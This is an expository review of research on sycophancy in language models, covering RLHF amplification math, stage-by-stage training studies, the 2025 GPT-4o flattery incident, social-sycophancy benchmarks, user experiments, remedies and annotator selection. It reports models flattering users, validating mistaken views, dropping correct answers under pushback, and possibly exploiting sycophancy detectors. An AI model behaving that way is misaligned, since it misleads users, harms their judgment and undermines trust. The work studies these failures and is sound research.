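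*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis from Meta, suggests that the preference for agreement varies with how developers collect the data. It cites the survey, and Claudia Shi co-wrote both papers. The researchers used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. Each gap below is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

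| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims (points) | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, for example, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that this could still be harmful, because a model trained mostly on users who are right might learn that agreement itself is rewarded.

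The differences between datasets give some support to the survey's view that the problem is tractable, since developers can choose their annotators and what to ask them. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, and the researchers did not train models on them to compare the results.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference for agreement in the data makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model's possible answers either agree with it or correct it. In the ideal version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight, e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

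Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let m₁ be the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of the correcting ones. After training,

share that agrees = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

If 30% of answers agree at first, and the average weights are 1.5 for agreeing (m₁) and 1.0 for correcting (m₀), the new share is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.70), or 39%. Agreement rises whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. The rise is smaller if the model rarely agrees at first, as when it is sure of the facts. With the same weights, a starting share of 2% would rise to only 3%.

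The difference in weights comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, since only these can give one group a higher reward than the other. With unlimited data and the usual reward model, the average difference in reward equals the average log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer. If they choose it 60% of the time in every such pair, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. When β is 1 and the rewards within each group are equal, this gives exactly the weights of 1.5 and 1.0 in the example. Doubling β would raise the agreeing share to 49% without any change in the annotators' preference.

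Harder training doesn't always increase agreement, because a few very high rewards can dominate the averages. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while 10% of the correcting answers get 5 and the rest get 0. Agreeing answers then have the higher average reward, and gentle training (β = 0.1) raises agreement from 30% to 31%. At β = 1, the few high-reward corrections dominate, and agreement falls to 7%.

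Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above accuracy, using questions from earlier tests by Sharma and colleagues. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with open reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the factual answers did on the rest.

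This difference also predicted the effect of using a reward model to select answers. Picking the best answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement received a higher reward and reduced it on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the mathematics. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may have differed in tone, and a reward model might just score an encouraging tone higher. In some of the paper's prompts, the user also suggests the correct answer. If these count towards the figure, it overstates how often reward models favour false beliefs.

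*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in the option they named, so the bias it found doesn't depend on tone. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, models that had favoured the right answer switched to the wrong one between 22% and 55% of the time, depending on the model.

Neither measurement shows that the bias came from annotators. A small reward model may lack the knowledge to answer a test question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and may treat the user's opinion as evidence. Greater honesty from annotators would not supply that knowledge.

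### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward:

1. When the user is wrong, subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. This lowers the average weight of these answers from m₁ to m₁·e^(−βλ).
2. Agreement stays at its starting share if the two groups now have the same average weight, so set m₁·e^(−βλ) = m₀.
3. Solving for the penalty gives λ = (1/β)·ln(m₁/m₀). If m₁ is no greater than m₀, no penalty is necessary.

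In the example, with β equal to 1, the penalty is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. This cancels the annotators' 60–40 preference and keeps agreement at 30%. A smaller penalty would let agreement rise, and a larger one would change the model more than necessary. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities within each group, so training can still favour clear corrections over confusing ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that do not increase agreement, the one this penalty produces is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF.

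The penalty prevents an increase but does not remove the sycophancy present at the start. It also requires a way to detect agreement and to tell when the user is wrong. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the model may learn to exploit them. The paper does not test the penalty in training.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may prefer agreement either because they find supportive answers kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be greatest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the user and the annotator are then the same person. This conjecture is untested. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions, the gap for invalid moral claims was large, which fits the conjecture, but the overall gap was smaller than in HH-RLHF.

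Replacing people with an AI judge may not prevent sycophancy, although Shapira and colleagues take their analysis as support for non-human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness, that they expected to encourage sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on an AI judge's scores. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average when the guides emphasised these values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. The effect is modest, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results, but it arose without any annotator preferring flattery.

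### What models do before any feedback

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy at each stage of training. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families (OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). Each family has a *base model*, with only pretraining, and at least one version with post-training as well. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 share a base model.

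Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Most earlier studies counted how often the answer changed, but that count mixes the influence of the sentence with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues separate the two by reading the probability that the model gives each option:

firmness = ln P(own answer) − ln P(suggested answer), before the suggestion

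push = firmness − the same difference after the suggestion

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested answer, B, 20%. Its firmness is the log of that ratio, ln 3, or about 1.1. After post-training, the probabilities are 97% and 1%, so the firmness is about 4.6. A push of 2 would change the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's, even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

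Post-training made the models much firmer in their answers. It multiplied the typical lead of a model's preferred answer over its next choice by between 2 and 20, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. The later models changed their answers less often mainly because they were firmer.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's opinion swayed it more than the opinion of a stranger who was usually wrong. The researchers compared each base model with the released model trained from it, using ten such contrasts in each of four question sets. The contrast went in the same direction for both models in 196 of 200 cases.

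Some of this influence is hardly deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing but had at least half as much influence as a professor's statement. In the base models, a professor's or user's opinion added only about one unit of influence beyond that. Post-training raised this extra influence to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. It stayed roughly the same in Llama 3.1 and ended at a similar level in Tülu 3. Deference therefore begins in pretraining, but some kinds of post-training strengthen it considerably.

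The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. The base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, whether its confidence had been low or high. Even on the fifth of questions where they had been most confident, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

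Models switched answers even more often when the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers, but Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter, so post-training doesn't inevitably make models switch this often. Base models switched too; Llama 3.1's did so about half the time.

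"Post-training" covers more than RLHF, so the result is limited evidence about human feedback. Tülu 3 was most sycophantic after supervised training on example answers, before it had trained on any preference comparisons, and preference training then reduced its sycophancy. In OLMo-2, sycophancy increased at every stage.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy emerged in OLMo-3 during preference training. Peter Hase co-wrote both that paper and the survey. Supervised training on only the preferred answers increased sycophancy less than half as much, so the contrast between better and worse answers mattered. But sycophancy rose even when the comparisons did not favour it, and removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. The researchers attribute the behaviour to the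 teacher model behind the data. If they are right, preference training can spread sycophancy even when no annotator has rewarded it.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) offers another kind of evidence against preference data as the source of sycophancy. It scored samples of training data by how closely they matched a pattern of internal model activity associated with sycophancy. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the supervised and preference examples had almost the same average score, and both scored higher than the pretraining text.

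### Why earlier studies disagreed

The distinction between deferring and giving way explains many of the earlier contradictions. As Yao and colleagues point out, Perez and colleagues (2022) measured agreement with opinions in the prompt and found it in models not trained with RLHF. Hong and colleagues (2025) measured how assistants responded to repeated objections and found that alignment training made them give way more. Both findings can be right because they describe different behaviours. Counting changed answers added to the confusion, because a model that changes its answers less often appears less sycophantic even if the user's opinion influences it just as much.

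Findings on sycophancy in base models still conflict. Yao and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy towards opinions in the prompt. They also cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers after a challenge that gave no reason. Differences in the prompts or models might explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do.

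The main results of Yao and colleagues come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems. Claims in the prompt still influenced models with up to 72 billion parameters in additional tests, but those tests did not cover giving way in conversation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The study didn't measure praise or validation, so the origin of that third kind of sycophancy is less clear.

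Several groups published stage-by-stage studies of the survey's question in 2026, though neither Shapira and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues cite the survey. The most direct test would be to train copies of one model on sets of human comparisons that differ only in how often annotators preferred agreement with a mistaken user. None of these studies included that test, so the share of sycophancy that comes from annotators is still unknown.

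## Sycophancy in deployed assistants

Feedback from users seems to have increased sycophancy in one well-documented case. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company withdrew it within days and published two explanations.

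### What went wrong with GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting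 sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.

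The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would try some updates on volunteers first and give more weight to testers' impressions and to users' long-term satisfaction.

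The episode supports the warning from experiments with simulated users that training on ratings can make a model worse, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, several things changed at once, and the company has published neither the training data nor a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. Neither account identifies the source of the primary reward signal. If it came from paid annotators, their judgments were restraining sycophancy in this case.

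### From factual agreement to social sycophancy

Early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would endorse a false statement, but people seeking advice often make no statement that can be checked. In an example quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said that leaving the rubbish there wasn't wrong and praised the person's intention to clean up.

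*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this *social sycophancy* and defines it as excessive protection of a person's *face*, a term from sociology for the self-image someone wants to present. Its benchmark, first released in 2025, measures four forms. The table compares the average results for 11 models with people's answers to the same advice questions.

| Form | What the model does | Models | People |
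|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Reassures users that their feelings or views are justified | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedges instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepts the user's account of the problem | 88% | 60% |
| Moral | Clears both parties to the same conflict | 48% | Not measured |

The first three rows come from 3,027 advice questions. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts whose writers the readers had blamed. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human labellers at least 83% of the time. The headline result is that models protected the user's face 45 percentage points more often than people did. (The averages given for the two datasets are slightly higher, at 47 and 46 points.)

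A model that responds differently from people isn't necessarily at fault, since strangers on Reddit can be blunt and some worried people need reassurance. The moral test tries to avoid this problem. It uses 1,591 conflicts in which readers had sided with the writer, and GPT-4o rewrites each one from the other party's point of view. A model then reads each version separately and says whether the writer was at fault. The share of conflicts in which it found neither party at fault ranged from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for a small Llama model.

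Much of this effect may come from leniency, or from accepting whichever side of the story the model reads, rather than from siding with the user. A model that chose each verdict at random with equal odds would clear both parties 25% of the time, and one that rarely blamed anybody would do so much more often. When the researchers rewrote the conflicts in the third person, so that neither party was the user, GPT-4o cleared both parties in 35% of cases, down from 40%, and the largest Llama model did so in 68%, up from 67%. A user who wants an independent opinion is badly served either way, but a remedy aimed at flattery might not help.

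In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 points, though it remained substantial.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for social sycophancy in preference data. In comparisons involving advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, against 33% of the rejected ones. In HH-RLHF, 47% of preferred answers and 41% of rejected ones were indirect. Training can amplify small differences like these. But the preferred answers were no more likely than the rejected ones to accept the user's framing, so these data provide no evidence that annotators' choices taught models to accept it.

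### How flattering answers affect users

An overlapping group tested how such answers affect the people who read them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone whom Reddit readers had blamed for a conflict, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either approving or disapproving.

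The table shows how much approval changed the participants' answers on seven-point scales, compared with disapproval.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
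| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, and in the second, some participants were told that a person had written it. Neither change significantly affected how far approval shifted people's judgment of the conflict. A cooler tone or a label saying "written by AI" is therefore unlikely to protect users. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

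The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. The third experiment also had no independent verdict on who was at fault. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the approving chatbot gave them the better answer. Intentions to apologise were measured minutes after a chat, and participants may not have acted on them.

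Even so, the results suggest that user ratings won't correct sycophancy. Participants gave higher ratings to the answers that made them more certain and less willing to make amends, so collecting more ratings of this kind would strengthen the signal in favour of such answers. Delayed ratings worked well in the simulated shopping experiment because buyers found out what they had bought. They may work less well for personal advice, since someone who never apologises may never find out whether an apology would have saved the friendship.

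### Remedies and users who are right

A remedy for sycophancy has to reduce unwarranted agreement without making the model contradict people who are right. Most tests measure only unwarranted agreement, so a model that disagreed with everyone would score very well on many of them.

One approach is to train on artificial examples. Jerry Wei and four co-authors (2023) used survey questions whose correct answer didn't depend on the user's stated opinion. In principle, the model still learns to agree with users who are right. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports that the training reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on questions of the same type, but not on questions about philosophy or politics.

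Papadatos and Freedman changed the reward instead. Rachel Freedman also co-wrote the 2023 survey, which the paper cites. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect answers labelled as sycophantic or not.
2. Train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity and gives each answer t a sycophancy score S(t).
3. Subtract a multiple of that score from the original reward R(t), so that the new reward is R(t) − λS(t).
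4. Generate up to 32 answers and keep the one with the highest new reward.

The value of λ was chosen so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward. In the test, a user said they really liked or really disliked each of 300 poems. As the number of candidate answers grew, the comments depended more on the user's opinion when the original reward was used to pick the answer, and less when the new reward was used.

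This is encouraging, but the experiment only selected among finished answers, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn to exploit the probe during training. It also can't show whether the penalty would hurt users who are right, because a poem has no correct assessment.

In theory, penalizing agreement could make a model agree less often with users who are right. In the earlier example from Shapira and colleagues, a penalty of 0.41 multiplied the weight of every agreeing answer by about two-thirds. If the user is right, 90% of the model's answers agree, and the reward is otherwise the same for every answer, the penalty would lower agreement to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If the model were unsure and agreed half the time, agreement would fall to 40%. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose avoids this only if developers can tell when the user is wrong.

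Written rules take less work, but they depend on enforcement. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the faulty update. OpenAI says its emergency change to the system prompt mitigated much of the harm, but it gave no figures.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues got discouraging results from telling models to show less of each form of sycophancy "when it is appropriate to do so". On the advice questions, GPT-4o's rate of accepting the user's framing fell from 94% to about 2%, compared with 60% for people. Its rate of validation rose from 78% to 93% despite the instruction. The model seems to have applied each instruction to nearly every question or to almost none. The fall to 2% is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a remedy can make a model challenge people needlessly.

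Training on comparisons gave better results, perhaps because the researchers included both kinds of example, preferring a less affirming answer where people had not affirmed the writer and a more affirming one where they had. On new advice questions, a small Llama model's excess over people fell from roughly 59 points to 38 for validation, from 73 to 11 for indirectness, and only from 30 to 19 for framing. A version trained on validation alone validated users less often than people did.

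Some of the trained models also got a perfect score on the moral test because they usually failed to give either verdict. A model loses points only when it clears both parties in a conflict, so it can pass by giving no answer. Developers who use such a test to approve releases would need to add cases where the user is right and check that the model says so. Many groups now measure sycophancy, but few have studied this side effect.

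### Testing the product people use

A release test can only stop a sycophantic model from reaching users, and only if it measures the right behaviour. OpenAI said when it released GPT-5 that it had worked to minimise sycophancy. In *ELEPHANT*, GPT-5 cleared both parties to a conflict 22% of the time, well below the average. But it accepted the user's assumptions in 95% of statements such as "I still believe he was my soulmate", more often than any other model.

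Other measurements suggest that open flattery did decline. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a 2026 audit by Kirgis and colleagues that measured obvious praise and sycophancy in long conversations. The average intensity was 1.98 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for GPT-5. OpenAI may have reduced the open sycophancy that had embarrassed it more than the less visible kinds.

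Klem and Peters tested four newer models with questions from *ELEPHANT*. They sent the same questions through each company's API, which software developers use, and its public chat page. The table gives the share of results that were sycophantic, with all four forms combined.

| Model | API | Chat page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
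| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These are raw rates with no human comparison, so they can't show whether models have improved on the 45-point gap in *ELEPHANT*. The differences between the two columns are more informative because the questions were the same. These differences matter because 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy tested models mainly through APIs, according to a review that Klem and Peters cite. Such studies may underestimate the sycophancy that most users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini see.

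DeepSeek's lower overall rate on the chat page comes from the moral test, where it cleared both parties 43.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% through the API. Companies may give their chat pages extra instructions that make the model sound warmer, and Klem and Peters cite evidence that training a model to be warm increases sycophancy. But they can't identify the cause from their study, and warmth would not explain DeepSeek's lower rate.

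The tests OpenAI promised are voluntary. In their study of users, Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm, and propose that regulators require audits of models' behaviour before release. They also cite reports linking sycophantic AI to serious harm, including coverage of a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. If regulators require audits, Klem and Peters's results suggest that auditors should test the chat page as well as the API.

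## Who gives the feedback

People often disagree about whether a user is right on a moral or political question, so what a model learns about them depends on whose judgments the developer collects. The developer has to decide whom to ask, whether those people should give their own opinion or someone else's, and how to combine conflicting answers. The survey's first problem, the difficulty of finding representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them, is about whom to ask and what to ask them for.

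These decisions can undermine one another. A company could recruit a representative sample of the world's population but tell everyone to apply its own rules, or it could ask people for their own opinions but discard the unusual ones.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's early annotators

Casper and colleagues give annotator demographics for two early projects. Roughly half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic hired a group that was 68% white from an initial pool that was 82% white, though its evaluators were closer to the general population in other respects, such as sex. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. They did not know the exact cause, but they pointed out that OpenAI had selected annotators who agreed with its researchers.

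Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote openly that they were "aligning to our preferences". They wrote the annotators' instructions, settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic mostly let its crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It chose them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not for agreement with its staff.

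This difference affects how much the demographic figures matter. If OpenAI's contractors had imitated the researchers perfectly, replacing Filipino annotators with Norwegian ones would have changed nothing. Real imitation is imperfect, and vague instructions leave room for annotators' own views, but Anthropic's annotators had much more room for theirs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a project manager or client often chooses which values to apply, so many annotators have little say.

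### When a representative sample matters

Coyne argues that developers rarely say what role they want annotators to play, and describes three possibilities. Annotators may *extend* the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, as representatives of the public whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when it disagrees.

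| Role | A suitable question | Whom to choose | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who judge as the developer would | Treat it as error |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this answer true? | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Usually go with the majority |
| Evidence about public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Record the share who hold each view |
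| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | A random, representative sample | Find a fair rule, perhaps majority voting |

If annotators are only extending the developer's judgment, they don't need to be representative, and Coyne even expects them to resemble the developer's staff. A representative sample matters most for measuring public opinion or giving the public authority.

On questions of fact, adding annotators can help. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than wrong. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, as people may be about a common misconception, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

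Some harms are visible mainly to the people they affect. Suppose only one person in a hundred would recognise that a phrase is a threat against their community. A random sample of 40 people, the size of InstructGPT's labelling workforce, has a 67% chance of including nobody who would recognise it. Developers who want to find such harms need a *diverse* group, with people from many backgrounds, even if its proportions differ from the population's.

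The authority role is the hardest to defend, because the company writes the questions and employs the people who answer them. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them to make decisions. That comparison works only if the company doesn't interfere. If it selects annotators for agreement with its staff, or overrules them when it dislikes the result, it can't claim that the public decided. Coyne warns that a company that makes this claim anyway may appear less responsible for its model's harms than it is.

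### What differed between groups

PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores, was an early attempt to collect feedback from a much wider range of people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) cite the survey in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* when they criticise earlier datasets for small or biased samples. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific. They matched the UK and US samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. For other countries they ran 33 separate studies, so that places with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

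Participants chose what to discuss, though some conversations had to be about their values or a subject that people in their community disagreed about. Up to four of 21 chatbots replied to the opening message, and participants rated each reply on a sliding scale, with no guidelines about what made a reply good.

Groups differed somewhat in what they discussed, with older people talking about elections and travel more than younger people did. Kirk and colleagues tested links between identity and topic and found that 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Groups also ranked the chatbots differently. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, because even random samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings.

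A further experiment measured how much it matters who chooses the model:

1. Draw a panel from the UK or US sample. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people chosen at random, and others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all at least 45 years old.
2. Let the panel choose the chatbot that it rated highest on average.
3. Give that chatbot to everyone, and use the ratings to estimate how satisfied each group would be.

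Smaller panels were more likely to choose a chatbot that suited the population poorly. In the US, all-male panels made worse choices for the population than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels seemed to make slightly better choices for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't white. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panels and missed this difference.

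When the most popular chatbot in the US sample appeared beside three others picked at random, people chose it 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but more than half the time they preferred one of the others. Better recruitment can reveal such disagreement but can't remove it.

### Why varied people need varied answers

An annotator can only choose among the answers on the screen. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and every candidate reply offers secular comfort. A religious annotator who wanted a reply about faith will pick a secular one, and the data will not show that anything was missing.

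*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was a standard answer from a Llama model.

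They scored the choices on two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from *survival* values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which emphasise individual autonomy. People in every country varied widely, with the largest concentration near the middle of both scales. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores lay in the range the models covered.

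The other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose the standard Llama answer, so it can't show how many people were content with that answer. The models' scores also came from an AI judge, which matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time.

The lack of variety matters more for training. Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. With this method, 30% of sets of four answers included one that expressed survival values, and only 15% included one that expressed traditional values. A company could not learn from the other 85% who prefers traditional answers, however many religious annotators it hired.

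As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely in the same set. It raised the shares to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

They then tested whether models could learn a given set of values from PRISM's questions. An AI judge chose the answers that best fitted, for example, traditional values, and they trained a model on those choices. When the judge chose from ordinary answers, even the original ones from 21 models, the trained model beat the version without this training only slightly more than half the time. When the judge chose from varied answers by a single model, the trained model won about 70–90% of the time. The judge applied the same values throughout, so the models needed more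 varied answers to learn them.

Zhang and colleagues used the same method to collect Community Alignment, the Meta dataset in which annotators showed little overall preference for agreement. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. HH-RLHF came from 115 annotators and is entirely in English. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country, while PRISM paid £9 an hour. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers. Researchers can therefore see how opinions divide, which they need to know to build reward models that represent several groups.

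Researchers are now actively studying whom to ask for feedback, with large public datasets and new work in 2026. But neither PRISM nor the training experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much a model changes when different people supply its training data. PRISM's panels chose among finished chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues used an AI judge with uniform aims. A direct test would have several groups rate the same answers, train one copy of a model on each group's ratings, and compare the copies. This would test the survey's concern that training amplifies biases from annotators' backgrounds.

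### Asking the public about the rules

The public can also help write the rules that a model follows. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, trained a model with public input. Coyne describes this approach as letting an outside group choose the principles on the grounds that it is representative or has some other source of legitimacy.

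This gives people more say than rating answers one at a time, because a principle also applies to cases that nobody has rated. But the AI still decides what the principle means in each case. Two groups could agree that a chatbot should "respect all religions" but disagree about whether it may joke about one.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which OpenAI asked people to judge examples and then inferred rules from their judgments. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained the rankings, and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI deliberately made three of the four answers different, much as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

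The reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50%. The average could also hide a dissatisfied minority. Agreement would be 80% if the model matched everyone equally well, but also if it matched four-fifths of people 90% of the time and the rest 40%. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It also acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules.

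OpenAI turned the gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested new wording, and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants.

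Company staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news report, says the guidelines on political content were among those updated. OpenAI had sensible reasons to be cautious, since people who judge one political message at a time may not consider the effect of someone generating a million. But in Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about public opinion and had no authority over the outcome.

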